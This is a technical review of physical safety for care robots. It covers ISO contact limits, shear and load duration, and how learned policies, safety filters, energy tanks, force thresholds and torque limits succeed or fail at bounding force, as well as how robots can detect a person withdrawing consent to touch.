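The limits in ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2025) fit care slightly better because they cover intentional as well as accidental contact between people and machines. They apply only to adults and exclude contact above the shoulders, so they don't cover feeding. The numbers may change because ISO has referred the draft back to its committee.

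The draft sets separate limits for frequent contact and for contact that happens to the same person no more than once a day. When a machine keeps pressing after the first touch, the limits are 22 N and 28 N/cm² for frequent contact, and 43 N and 54 N/cm² for the less frequent kind. The frequent-contact limits are meant to stay below the level that causes pain. The 22 N limit is between a tenth and a fifth of the industrial force limits for the same parts of the body.

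These force limits equal the pressure limits multiplied by the smallest contact area that the draft allows, 0.8 cm². This makes sense for a narrow machine part but is restrictive for a massage robot. A 20 cm² pad pressing with 50 N would be far below the pressure limit but at more than double the force limit. The draft exempts lifting or moving a person from the force limit. The machine may use whatever force the movement needs and may apply it gradually.

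The draft also casts doubt on a new category of weak industrial robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the Class I robots introduced by the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. Their moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, and their design keeps them to 250 mm/s and 50 N even if no safety function limits them. This is attractive for a learned controller because no output from the policy could make the robot push harder. Because of these limits, ISO accepts performance level b for their safety functions instead of the level d it normally requires.

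Ferraro and colleagues calculate that a Class I robot could produce at most 100 N/cm² on the smallest contact area in the standard, which they note is below the Mainz limits for every part of the body. But it is more than three times the draft's 28 N/cm². The Mainz limits may be higher partly because they use the third quartile, a level at which most participants had already felt pain. A Class I robot that touches the same person every day could therefore still hurt them.

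### Harms that a force limit misses

*Shear* is force along the skin instead of into it. It matters most for exoskeletons, whose cuffs slide slightly at each step. In the clinical trials of stationary gait robots reviewed earlier, more than half of the adverse events involved skin or other soft tissue. Behrens and colleagues could not examine how shear affects pain, because the equipment they used for pinching measured force in only one direction.

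The ISO draft limits shear to 5 N/cm² for a single slide. For rubbing once a second, the limit falls over time, reaching 2.5 N/cm² after half an hour. The values come from one study, so they are a provisional guide.

The shear that a sliding cuff can produce is its pressure multiplied by the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.5, a cuff that presses on the thigh with 5 N/cm² reaches the long-term shear limit of 2.5 N/cm². The industrial pressure limit for the thigh muscle is 250 N/cm², which is 50 times higher than the cuff's pressure. A cuff can therefore cause a blister at a pressure too low to trigger any force monitor. At one stride a second, the cuff rubs the same patch of skin 1,800 times in half an hour of walking.

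*Dose* is how much load the tissue receives over time. The industrial limits distinguish only between the first half second and everything after it, so they allow the same clamping force for five seconds as for an hour. The draft, however, lowers its limits by about half both for frequent pressing and for half an hour of rubbing.

A useful stop condition would set a maximum time for each level of pressure and require a rest before the robot returned to the same place. Limiting only the dose, measured as pressure multiplied by time, would be too simple. Pressing with 3 N/cm² for 30 minutes gives the same dose as pressing with 60 N/cm² for 90 seconds, but the two would probably affect the skin differently. The robot would also have to keep its dose record after a restart, or a pause of a few seconds could reset the count.

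A modest force can injure a joint if it acts far from the joint, because torque is the force multiplied by that distance. A robot that pulls sideways on the wrist with 30 N, half a metre from the shoulder, applies a torque of 15 newton-metres to the shoulder. At the industrial limit of 160 N for the wrist, it would apply 80 newton-metres. That limit is the same whether the arm hangs loosely or is already at the end of its range. A stroke can leave a person with a shoulder that moves through only part of its normal range, so a dressing robot needs a joint-angle limit set for that person as well as an estimate of the torque.

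Around a wound, a fresh surgical scar or a drip in the arm, the robot needs a no-touch zone rather than a force limit, and it should stop if it loses track of where that zone is. The volunteers in the threshold studies had healthy skin, so no fraction of their limits would be sensible for an open sore.

A push can cause a fall that does more harm than the push. The ISO draft excludes injuries after the first contact, such as those from falling. A 40 N push on the shoulder is well below the industrial limit, but it might topple someone standing unsteadily beside a bed.

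### Testing cuffs on artificial skin

It would be unethical to injure volunteers to find the point at which a cuff injures skin. ISO/TR 23482-1, a 2020 technical report on test methods for personal care robots, includes a test that uses surrogate skin for robots strapped to the body. One annex specifies the mechanical properties of an artificial *hypodermis*, the soft layer beneath the skin, and of what lies under it. Another covers taking measurements on the surrogate skin and checking it for damage.

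This approach suits exoskeletons. Engineers can repeat a cuff's movement thousands of times and then examine the material, so the test accounts for both rubbing and duration. They can also test combinations of pressure and shear that would be unacceptable on a person.

The results still need careful interpretation because artificial skin does not swell, become inflamed or heal between sessions, and one material cannot represent both a healthy 30-year-old and someone with diabetes. The manufacturer also chooses the tests and their settings, based on its own risk assessment. ISO warns that when it published the report, few laboratories could run the tests, nobody had evaluated them broadly, and nobody had formally compared results between laboratories. Even after a cuff passes, each new wearer should therefore start with short sessions, and someone should check the wearer's skin after each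 session.

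## How can a learned policy be kept within a force limit?

The most reliable way to keep a learned policy within a force limit is to enforce the limit outside the policy, in the motors, the low-level controller or a separate monitor. Training can make high forces rare, but it can't rule them out. But two popular kinds of outside mechanism limit energy instead of force, so they don't limit how hard an arm presses once it has stopped moving.

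### Penalising force during training

The simplest method is to lower the reward during training when forces are high. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm, where the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. The researchers set a limit of 50 N and trained the policy in simulation, with a flat 0.5 kg plate in place of the hand.

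They wrote the safety reward as two formulas, one for forces below the limit and one for forces above it, but both simplify to the same expression:

r_safety = F_limit − F

The safety reward falls by one point for every newton, and at 50 N it only changes from positive to negative. In the final version it had a weight of 2, and the policy also earned 500 points for reaching the object. Leaving aside smaller terms for smooth movement, touching the hand with 10 N scored 580 points, 50 N scored 500 and 100 N scored 400. Never reaching the object scored less than zero. Training on this reward favours a gentle touch but does not enforce the 50 N limit, because hitting the hand at twice that force still scores higher than not reaching the object.

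A policy trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated trials, and adding a safety reward cut this to 13%. The researchers then doubled the weight of the safety reward and added terms that penalised jerky movement and favoured small steps near the hand. The violation rate fell to 0.2%, and the robot completed the task in 87.7% of trials. At a 0.2% violation rate, a robot that took 20 objects a day from someone's hand would exceed 50 N about once every 25 days.

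The rate also applies only to the simulated hand. When the researchers added random variation to the policy's actions to imitate real conditions, the gripper's speed sometimes spiked late in the approach. They concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* treats the force limit as a condition on training instead of as part of the score. Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy with two such methods. One broke the limit in 2.41% of trials and completed the task in only 33%. The other matched their policy's 0.2% violation rate but completed the task in 56% of trials. These methods shape what the policy learns but do not check its commands after training.

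### Adding force to the policy's inputs

A policy that uses only camera images cannot respond to a pull that leaves the picture unchanged. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, addressed this in an earlier dressing robot with a second neural network that predicts force. The main policy, trained on simulated images, proposes many small movements. For each one, the second network uses the scene and the last five force readings to predict the force that would follow. The robot then makes the movement that solves

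maximise π(a | o) subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy assigns to movement a when the camera shows scene o, F stands for the recent force readings, and d is the predicted force. The researchers set the limit τ at 5.4 N.

The force network was trained on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people, because simulators poorly reproduce the forces cloth exerts on a body. Ten new participants then tried three versions of the robot in 240 trials, holding their arms still. The sleeve covered 71% of the arm with the image-based policy alone and 81% with the force network added, while the average excess over the force limit fell from 0.39 N to 0.089 N. Limiting the force probably improved the dressing because it steered the gripper away from movements that would have snagged the sleeve.

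This limit is only as reliable as the network's force predictions. The average error was below 0.05 N for new participants, but the error could still be large at the moment of a snag, and some forces did exceed the limit. All the participants wore short-sleeved T-shirts, so the researchers do not know how well the network would predict the pull of a jacket over a jumper.

Prediction is also harder when the person moves. Hao and colleagues tested the same approach in simulation with moving arms. The sleeve covered 37% of the upper arm, barely more than the 36% covered by a policy without force information, because the network could not predict where the arm would go next. The total force over the next five steps had to stay below 40 N, so a single step could reach 35 N if the other four stayed at 1 N.

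Hao and colleagues instead fed the force readings directly into the policy. A neural network turns the camera's points into many internal numbers, called features. At several stages in their network, the force reading f determines how much to scale and shift these features:

feature′ = γ(f) × feature + β(f)

The same image can then lead to a different movement when the sleeve is pulling hard. In the simulated test, this policy covered 64% of the upper arm, compared with 44% for a version retrained in the same way on images alone. Participants in the human study agreed on average that the robot had used an appropriate force.

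This design doesn't forbid forceful movements, and the policy reacts slowly because it chooses only about one movement a second. If someone pulls their arm away at 20 cm/s and the robot's virtual spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m, the force grows by 40 N before the policy responds. The researchers average the noisy force readings over time, which adds more delay. The retraining data may not have prepared the policy for a sudden pull, because the script for those sessions called for slower movements than participants would naturally make.

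### Training a robot to give way

Many humanoid policies are rewarded for copying recorded human movements as exactly as possible, so they learn to overcome any outside force. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by pushing and pulling a Unitree G1's wrist with a force gauge. Moving the arm took 24.59 N with a policy trained for exact tracking and 51.14 N with one trained to withstand pushes of up to 30 N. Under both policies, the robot's torso tended to shift before the arm gave way, which often unbalanced the robot. Training a robot to withstand disturbances can therefore make it harder to push away, which is a serious fault if someone pushes it to refuse contact.

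The researchers trained a different policy to imitate a simple model of a compliant body. In this model, a virtual spring and damper pull each shoulder, elbow and hand towards its target, with a cap on their combined force f:

f_capped = min(1, τ/|f|) × f

If the spring and damper would pull with 40 N and the cap τ is 10 N, the model multiplies the force by a quarter. During training, τ varied between 5 and 15 N while simulated springs pushed and pulled the arms in many directions. The policy receives τ as an input, so an operator can change it during use.

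Lu and colleagues chose a setting of 5 N for a handshake and for holding a balloon, and 10 N for hugging a mannequin. At the 10 N setting, the arm gave way at about that force in several postures. The hugging forces also stayed steady when the researchers deliberately misplaced the mannequin, while the two stiffer policies pressed harder or failed to complete the movement.

However, the setting is an input to a neural network and does not limit the motors. The cap exists only in the model that the policy learned to imitate. A separate training penalty for excessive force began 10 N above the setting, so a handshake set to 5 N could reach 15 N without penalty. On the real robot, forces sometimes overshot the setting by 1 to 3 N, or up to 60% of the handshake setting. The cap also applies to each of the six points separately, so a hug at the 10 N setting could in principle press with 60 N in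 total.

This policy uses no force sensor. It responds to how far an outside force has moved the joints, so it can yield to a push on the forearm as well as on the hand. But without a sensor, the robot cannot check whether it has stayed within the force limit. Lu and colleagues suggest that precise control may require touch sensors. They also note that their simulated springs leave out friction and the way human tissue deforms.

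### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Many safety filters, the separate programs that check a policy's commands, use a *control barrier function*, a number h(x) that software calculates from the current state x of the robot and its surroundings. The designer chooses h so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a force limit, h could be the limit minus the current force. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

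dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. In the fastest decline that the rule allows, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. If an outside push makes h negative, the rule requires h to rise, so the robot has to back off.

A command that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the closest command that does:

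minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_policy is the policy's command and u is the command the motors receive. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) explain in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* that this filter suits AI-driven robots because it needs only a model of the robot and a definition of the limit, not access to the policy's internal workings. Engineers can also change the limit without retraining the policy.

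Suppose the limit is 20 N, α is 5 per second, and the filter assumes that flesh has a stiffness of 10 N/mm. An arm that advances at v mm/s then raises the force by 10v newtons per second, and the rule becomes

v ≤ 5 × (20 − F)/10

The table shows the speeds this permits. The last two columns assume a delay of 0.1 seconds before the filter can correct the speed.

| Force now | Permitted speed | Force after 0.1 s, stiffness as assumed | Force after 0.1 s, flesh three times stiffer |
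|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | Up to 10 mm/s forward | 10 N | 30 N |
| 10 N | Up to 5 mm/s forward | 15 N | 25 N |
| 16 N | Up to 2 mm/s forward | 18 N | 22 N |
| 20 N | No advance | 20 N | 20 N |
| 26 N | At least 3 mm/s backward | 23 N | 17 N |

The filter works when its stiffness value is correct. Over a bony part of the body, where the flesh is stiffer, the same speed can take the force past the limit almost at first touch. This overshoot results from the wrong stiffness and the delay together, since with no delay the wrong stiffness would only make the force approach the limit faster. A faulty sensor has a more direct effect, since one that reads 5 N too low lets the force reach 25 N.

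Few researchers have used barrier functions in this way. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes earlier applications to collision avoidance and energy limits. It found no applications that built safety measures directly into barrier functions for continuous, useful contact, such as in rehabilitation.

#### Limiting kinetic energy

Mulkana and colleagues added a filter of the more usual kind before they tested their policy on people. It limits the gripper's kinetic energy:

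h = E_max − ½mv²

If the gripper accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −mva, and the rule becomes

mva ≤ α(E_max − ½mv²)

The left side is the power that speeds up the gripper. It has to shrink as the gripper's energy approaches the limit, where it reaches zero. With the researchers' values of 0.30 J for E_max and 0.93 kg for m, the top speed is 0.80 m/s. Their software enforces this speed by scaling down any faster command without changing its direction.

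In 360 handovers between the real robot and twelve healthy participants, the peak force stayed below 10 N every time and below 7 N in 95% of trials. These are good results for the task, but every trial used both the trained policy and the filter, so they don't show how much each contributed. Even with no violations in 360 trials, the true violation rate could be almost 1%. The researchers had also told participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot finish. In a separate test of 30 reaches, the gripper ended within 1 cm of its target only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target.

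They say that the energy limit keeps the force below 50 N, but this depends on the stiffness of the hand. If the tissue absorbs all the energy, the earlier formula for compressed tissue gives a peak force of

F = √(2kE)

Liu and Althoff fitted a stiffness of 30 N/mm for a hand lying on a table. At that stiffness, an impact of 0.30 J would produce about 134 N. At 5 N/mm, their value for a free hand, the same impact would produce 55 N, or less once the hand recoiled. The low forces in the trials suggest that the gripper touched people's palms much more slowly than the filter allowed.

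The filter also uses a single value for the mass, although an arm's effective mass varies with its posture. If the true value were 3 kg, the same speed limit would allow 0.97 J, more than three times the intended energy.

Even with the right mass and stiffness, the filter would not detect a sustained push. An arm pressing on a trapped hand with 100 N has no kinetic energy while it is stationary, so h is at its maximum.

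An ordinary kinetic-energy limit also slows the robot when it moves away from the person. Zanella and colleagues therefore count only movement towards the expected contact:

K = ½m_d × max(v_d, 0)²

Here v_d is the speed towards the body and m_d is the effective mass in that direction. Suppose a washing robot with an effective mass of 4 kg moves along a leg at 0.6 m/s while approaching the skin at 0.1 m/s. If the mass is the same in both directions, the total kinetic energy is 0.74 J, but the motion towards the skin accounts for only 0.02 J. In experiments with a real arm, this filter allowed about four times the peak speed that a filter on total energy allowed with the same limit.

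This helps with stop conditions because the energy limit no longer slows the robot's retreat from a trapped limb, although the retreat still needs its own speed limit. The filter also requires the location of contact in advance. A filter set up for contact with a hand in front of the gripper does not protect someone beside the robot's elbow.

A filter's mathematical guarantee covers only the hazards its software has identified. Wu and colleagues tested their caregiving filter in a simulation of washing a person in bed, and the robot satisfied all the rules in 65.9% of time steps. With perfect perception, this rose only to 73.5%. The filter can relax some rules, such as those about the user's preferences, so a violation was not necessarily dangerous. But the researchers say the whole system's safety depends on how accurately it perceives the scene.

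### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* is a software budget that limits how much energy a controller can put into a movement. It is based on *passivity*. A passive system, such as a spring, cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received.

A robot whose policy can change the arm's stiffness may not be passive. Suppose the arm's imaginary spring is stretched by 5 cm and the policy raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m. The stored energy, ½Kx², rises from 0.25 to 1.25 J without any movement. The arm can then release the extra joule into whatever it is touching.

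Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, tested energy limits on a robot that found its way through a maze by touching the walls. A policy trained without the limits completed the task well in training but easily broke them in use. Including the limits in training saved energy but did not guarantee passivity. A filter on the policy's output did guarantee it but could disrupt the task, so the researchers recommend using both. They also limit how fast energy leaves the tank, because limiting the total alone does not ensure passivity.

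The tank in Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, is simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, software calculates the power p by multiplying the commanded force by the speed and ignoring the sign. It then multiplies the command by

γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p·Δt))

where P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a step. Finally, it subtracts the energy used:

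E_new = E − γ·p·Δt

A dressing robot that pulls a sleeve 60 cm along an arm with 8 N uses 4.8 J, so a tank of 5 J would be enough. If the gripper moves at 5 cm/s, the power is 0.4 W, which suggests a power limit of 0.5 W. If the sleeve drags and the policy commands 20 N at the same speed, the power would be 1 W, so γ is 0.5 and the robot pulls with 10 N. A full tank would last ten seconds at 0.5 W.

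If the sleeve then catches completely and the gripper stops, the speed and power fall to zero and γ returns to 1. The full 20 N reaches the person, and so would 100 N if the policy commanded it. A gripper that moves at 5 mm/s while pulling with 50 N uses only 0.25 W, and a full tank would let it continue for 20 seconds. The tank therefore does not limit the sustained pull that makes a snag dangerous. Zanella and colleagues similarly warn that passivity is not the same as contact safety, because it does not limit the energy that a particular contact could transfer to a person.

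Huang and colleagues tested their tank on a real arm that pushed boxes and slid a tool through a maze. In the maze, their main policy succeeded in 89% of trials, and 95% of the force readings were below about 8.5 N. But the power exceeded its limit 2.3% of the time, possibly because the tank scales the commanded force, while the tool can stick to the wall and then slip faster than the software predicts. A person would be less predictable than a maze because they can push back. In the simple version above, pushing the arm backwards would also drain the tank, since the formula ignores the direction of the power.

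### Force thresholds that trigger a stop

With a fixed threshold, the robot stops when the measured force exceeds a set value. The method needs no model of the policy, the body or the cloth, and engineers can calculate how reliably the sensor and switch will work. This makes it a good candidate for a safety function. Wu and colleagues used thresholds in their study of feeding and meal preparation with real users. When the robot brought food to the mouth, it switched to a compliant controller that used force readings, and it made an emergency stop if the force exceeded a preset limit.

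The stop threshold should be well above the forces the task normally needs. Sun and colleagues ended a dressing trial at 15 N, nearly three times the limit in their force-predicting network. This allowed for brief peaks that the network failed to predict.

A threshold triggers a stop only after the force has reached it, so it has to be lower than the highest acceptable force. In the earlier example of a delayed stop, a compliant arm moving at 50 mm/s added 4.5 N in a tenth of a second. To keep the force below 20 N with that delay, the threshold would have to be 15.5 N or less. A stiff arm would add 50 N in the same time, so no threshold could keep the force below 20 N. The arm would have to move more slowly or react faster.

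The sensor's position also matters. A sensor in the wrist measures only the forces on the parts beyond it, so it would register nothing if the robot's elbow leaned on someone's chest. It can also miss a pinch, because when the gripper closes on a fold of skin, its two fingers push with equal force in opposite directions and the forces cancel at the wrist. In the handover study, the wrist sensor recorded forces in every direction, but Mulkana and colleagues analysed only the force at right angles to the palm, so their figures leave out any sideways drag on the skin.

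Robots can instead estimate force from the torques at their joints, which also respond to contact along the arm. But the estimate depends on where the software assumes the contact is. Suppose the arm traps someone, pressing on them with a force of 50 N at a point 10 cm from a joint. The torque at that joint is 5 newton-metres. If the software assumes the contact is at the gripper, 80 cm from the joint, it calculates a force of only about 6 N, so an 18 N threshold would not trigger.

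A threshold on the torque itself would not help here, because an ordinary 8 N pull at the gripper produces 6.4 N·m. Comparing the torques at several joints can help locate the contact, since a force on the upper part of the arm produces no torque at the joints between it and the gripper. A pressure-sensitive cover would measure the contact more directly, and is probably worth the extra cost for a robot that leans over a bed.

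### Torque limits on exoskeletons

A learned exoskeleton controller commands torque directly, so engineers can limit its output with very little software. *Saturation* cuts off any command T that exceeds a maximum:

T_out = max(−T_max, min(T, T_max))

A *rate limit* restricts how much the torque can change between one step and the next:

|T_new − T_old| ≤ R·Δt

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends a similar approach to force in general. It defines safe contact by the force's size, rate of change and *impulse* (force accumulated over time), with different limits for different phases of a task.

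In the earlier example of a learned hip controller, a network error raised the assistance from 12 to 18 newton-metres. A maximum of 15 would halve the error, and would still limit the torque to 15 if the network commanded 90. With a rate limit of 100 newton-metres per second, a false command lasting a hundredth of a second could change the torque by only 1 newton-metre. These guarantees do not depend on the network's output, but they require the motor and its low-level controller to deliver the torque accurately.

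The rate limit can also prolong a torque that has become harmful. Suppose the exoskeleton is pushing the leg forward with 15 newton-metres when the wearer stumbles, and the network correctly commands 10 newton-metres in the opposite direction. The change takes a quarter of a second, which is a long time in a stumble. A designer could let the torque fall towards zero faster than it can rise, but for someone with paralysed legs, losing support quickly might cause a fall.

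Neither limit prevents the badly timed torque described earlier. A maximum that varies through the step could reduce that danger, but the device would have to identify the phase of the step correctly, and the software that does this may itself be learned. A fixed maximum should therefore remain as a backup.

A torque limit also does not directly limit the force on the skin. With a torque of 15 newton-metres at the hip, a cuff 30 cm away presses against the thigh with 50 N. If the cuff slips up to 20 cm from the hip, the force rises to 75 N, but a torque sensor at the motor gives the same reading. The most dependable limit is a motor too weak to cause harm, but it also limits how much help the wearer can get.

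### When the limit makes the task impossible

A strict limit will sometimes leave the robot with no permitted way to continue. In the dressing study by Sun and colleagues, this happened in about 4% of time steps, when the network predicted that every movement it had sampled would exceed 5.4 N. The robot then made the movement with the lowest predicted force. The researchers considered these cases uncommon and thought they had little effect on the dressing, and they suggested sampling more movements. Sampling more helps if a safe movement exists. If the sleeve has caught, slackening the fabric would be better than continuing with the least forceful movement.

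Barrier functions have a similar weakness, because their proof holds only while at least one command satisfies all the rules. Wu and colleagues also limit how far their filter can change a command, so the filter could have no solution when a command is far from safe. Incorrect rules can cause the same problem. In their simulations, a competing system produced false restrictions between objects, and the robot often stopped at a barrier that did not exist.

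An energy tank can run out while the robot is supporting part of someone's body. Lifting a person's 3 kg arm by 30 cm takes about 9 J. A 5 J tank would be empty after 17 cm, and the formula would then reduce the lifting force to zero, and the arm would fall. Lowering the arm also uses up the budget in this formula, so the robot would have to start lowering it after about 8 cm. A tank for lifting therefore needs a reserve that only the lowering procedure can use.

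At its highest setting of 15 N for each of six points, the gentle humanoid could support a person with at most 90 N, roughly the weight of 9 kg. Lu and colleagues demonstrated it helping someone to stand up. It may be able to steady a person who can nearly stand alone, but it could not hold them if their legs gave way.

A filter that only trims commands can leave the robot pushing at the limit for as long as the policy commands more force. Prolonged filtering should therefore be a separate stop condition. For example, a dressing robot that normally pulls with less than 8 N might use a filter to cap its pull at 12 N and slacken the sleeve if the filter has been intervening for two seconds. A separate monitor could stop the robot at 15 N, and a mechanical clip could release the fabric at 30 N.

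These values are illustrative and would need testing. The layers should also rely on different information. If the filter uses joint torques and the monitor uses a wrist sensor, one faulty sensor cannot disable both, and the clip works without a sensor.

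## How can a person withdraw consent, and how can a robot tell?

People can withdraw consent to a robot's touch with a word, a push, a turned head or any other sign that they no longer accept it. A robot can sense a clear word, a firm push or a hand letting go. There is much less evidence that it can recognise a refusal from a stiff arm or a pained face, so it should pause and ask when a sign is unclear.

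Force limits cannot replace consent, because a touch can be within every limit and still be unwanted. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 as they walked beside a wheeled robot with two arms. In separate trials, the participants held the robot's wrist, linked arms with it, rested a forearm on its forearm, or did not touch it.

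| Type of contact | Median force | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linking arms | 5.9 N | 7.4 |
| Holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 8.5 |
| Resting a forearm on the robot's | 14.3 N | 8.9 |

The contact with the least force got the worst rating. Participants with linked arms also tended to walk almost as far from the robot as the contact allowed. Even the highest of these median forces is less than a tenth of the industrial limit for the forearm, so a force monitor would have detected no problem in any of the trials.

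The purpose of a touch matters too. In *Touched by a Robot* (2011), Tiffany Chen and colleagues had a robot wipe the forearms of 56 people, using the same movement each time. The robot told some participants that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. Those who believed they were being cleaned responded more favourably. So someone who agrees to be washed has not necessarily agreed to be touched in the same way for comfort.

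### What a person agrees to

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, base their account of consent on the common law of intentional torts, which covers wrongs such as unwanted physical contact. They distinguish several kinds of consent:

- *Actual consent* is the person's own willingness. They may express it in words, or others may infer it from what they do, such as holding out an arm for a sleeve.
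- *Apparent consent* exists when the person is unwilling but someone else reasonably believes that they are willing. A nurse may take the blood pressure of a patient without knowing that the patient hates being touched.
- *Presumed consent* applies when nobody has asked but the person would probably agree, as when a bystander pushes a child out of the way of a car.
- *Constructive consent* overrides an objection. A police officer may keep a driver at the scene of an accident although the driver demands to leave.
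- *Reluctant consent* describes someone who goes along without objecting, such as a taxi passenger who says nothing about a route that brings back painful memories.

A robot can't directly observe whether a person is willing, so it usually has to rely on apparent consent. According to Sarathy and colleagues, people can no longer use apparent consent as a defence once they know that the other person objects. By analogy, a manufacturer would find it hard to defend software that detected a push and dismissed it as noise.

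Consent must also be voluntary, and the person must have the capacity to give it. They can attach conditions and revoke it at any time. Sarathy and colleagues therefore want robots to distinguish cues that grant, deny, withhold, revoke or set conditions on consent. "Not yet" should make a dressing robot wait, while "no more" should make it let go of the garment. "Only the right arm" lets it continue with part of the task.

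Sarathy and colleagues point out that asking before every movement would be tiresome. A dressing robot could instead ask before each stage that feels different to the person, since someone who agrees to put on a cardigan has not necessarily agreed to have a jumper pulled over their face. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the care ethicist Joan Tronto treats the response of the person receiving care as part of the care itself. For a robot, this means checking how the person responds throughout the task, because someone who agrees at the start may change their mind.

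A robot can also make refusal easier by showing what it is about to do. *Mirror Skin* (2025) describes a robot surface that displays where the robot is going to touch, so a person could refuse before contact begins. But participants in the forearm-wiping experiment tended to respond more favourably when the robot gave no spoken warning, though the researchers called this result inconclusive. A warning may be necessary for consent even if it makes the touch slightly less pleasant.

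Good information may not be enough either. Berzuk (2025) argues in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots that imitate human social behaviour can trigger the instincts people have towards other people. Someone might let a friendly robot continue just to be polite, which would be reluctant consent at best.

### When resistance may be the only refusal

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to follow an explanation or say no. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care. It also cites a finding that consent about personal information is confused with consent about the body in human-robot interaction research. A relative's signature on a form about cameras and data does not show that the person accepts being held by the wrist.

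According to Sarathy and colleagues, agreement from someone without capacity is not valid consent. That doesn't mean their refusal can be ignored. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to a particular decision at a particular time, and requires carers to consider the person's present wishes and feelings. Carers may use force against resistance only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the person and the force is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A robot cannot reliably make that judgement, so it should treat resistance as a refusal even when the person's agreement would not count as consent.

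Some researchers use *assent*, a person's agreement in the moment, as a practical substitute for consent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the person is lying on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes.

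This rule could endanger an unconscious person, who does not assent either. An exception for unconsciousness would fix this, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, already lists unconsciousness as something a care robot could measure. A robot should still be able to call an ambulance when someone is silent, but touch requires a different default, and the robot should not treat silence as permission to start undressing them.

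Many carers would object that some care has to be finished once it has begun. If a person with dementia struggles while a carer changes a soiled incontinence pad, stopping halfway may leave them cold, exposed and at risk of skin damage. An example rule in *LEGOS-SLEEC* follows similar reasoning. If dressing has started, the room is colder than 16°C and the person is underdressed, the robot must finish within one minute, with no exception for a person who changes their mind.

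This objection is strong for a few tasks but weak for most. A massage, a meal or a hair wash can usually wait. Where stopping halfway would be dangerous, the robot can make the few movements needed to reach a safe state without continuing the task. If the care cannot wait, a human carer should decide what to do, because the carer can comfort the person, try again in ten minutes and answer for any decision to use force. In an understaffed care home at night, that carer may take an hour to arrive. That delay is a good reason not to give such tasks to a robot when no carer is nearby, but it does not justify building a robot that overpowers its patient.

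### Which signs can a robot detect?

Every sign of refusal also has innocent explanations, as the table shows.

| Sign | How a robot could sense it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "no" or crying out | Microphone | The person is talking to someone else |
| Pushing the robot away | Force sensor or pressure-sensitive skin | They want it to take a different path, or need to steady themselves |
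| Stiffening | Higher resistance when the robot moves a limb | A muscle spasm, cold, or an attempt to help |
| Turning the head | Camera or motion sensor | Someone has entered the room |
| Letting go | Loss of pressure on a handle or the robot's body | Their hand is tired |
| Showing pain in the face | Camera | Concentration, bright light or pain with another cause |

#### Letting go

Studies of hugging robots provide some of the best evidence for treating letting go as a signal to stop. In *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2019), Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker had 30 people each hug a robot 12 times, varying how hard it squeezed and when it released them. Participants preferred hugs in which the robot squeezed them and let go as soon as they were ready. In *The Six Hug Commandments* (2021), Block, Kuchenbecker and colleagues made reliable release one of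 six design principles for hugging robots.

Letting go of a hug is a clear sign because a hug takes effort from both sides. Someone having their back washed isn't holding on to anything, so they can't signal this way. Designers can sometimes add something the person can choose to hold. In the walking study by Leven and colleagues, the robot held out its arm, asked the participant to take hold and waited until they did. The participant started the contact and, when holding the wrist or resting a forearm, could end it by lifting their hand or arm away. A washing robot could similarly work only while the person held a soft handle, if their grip was reliable enough.

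Giving people a choice before contact can also show whether they want it. Leven and colleagues describe an earlier study in a nursing home in which four older people could walk with a robot with or without touching it, and only one chose to touch it. The study is tiny, but a trial that required everyone to touch the robot would not have shown that the other three preferred not to.

#### Pushing away

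In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered a robot arm in ten air-filled pads that detect pressure. When someone pressed a pad hard enough, the arm interrupted its task and moved away. It then returned to where it had been and resumed the task.

This response suits an accidental bump, but if the push was a refusal, the person would have to push again each time the arm came back. The paper cites earlier work that divides a robot's reactions to contact into those that preserve the task, relax it or abandon it. When the person is refusing, the robot should abandon the task.

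The arm ignored any push that raised the pressure in a pad by less than 6 hectopascals. Babayeva and colleagues chose this threshold by trial and error for their own robot and pads. A frail person might never reach it, so a care robot would need a threshold based on how hard its user can push.

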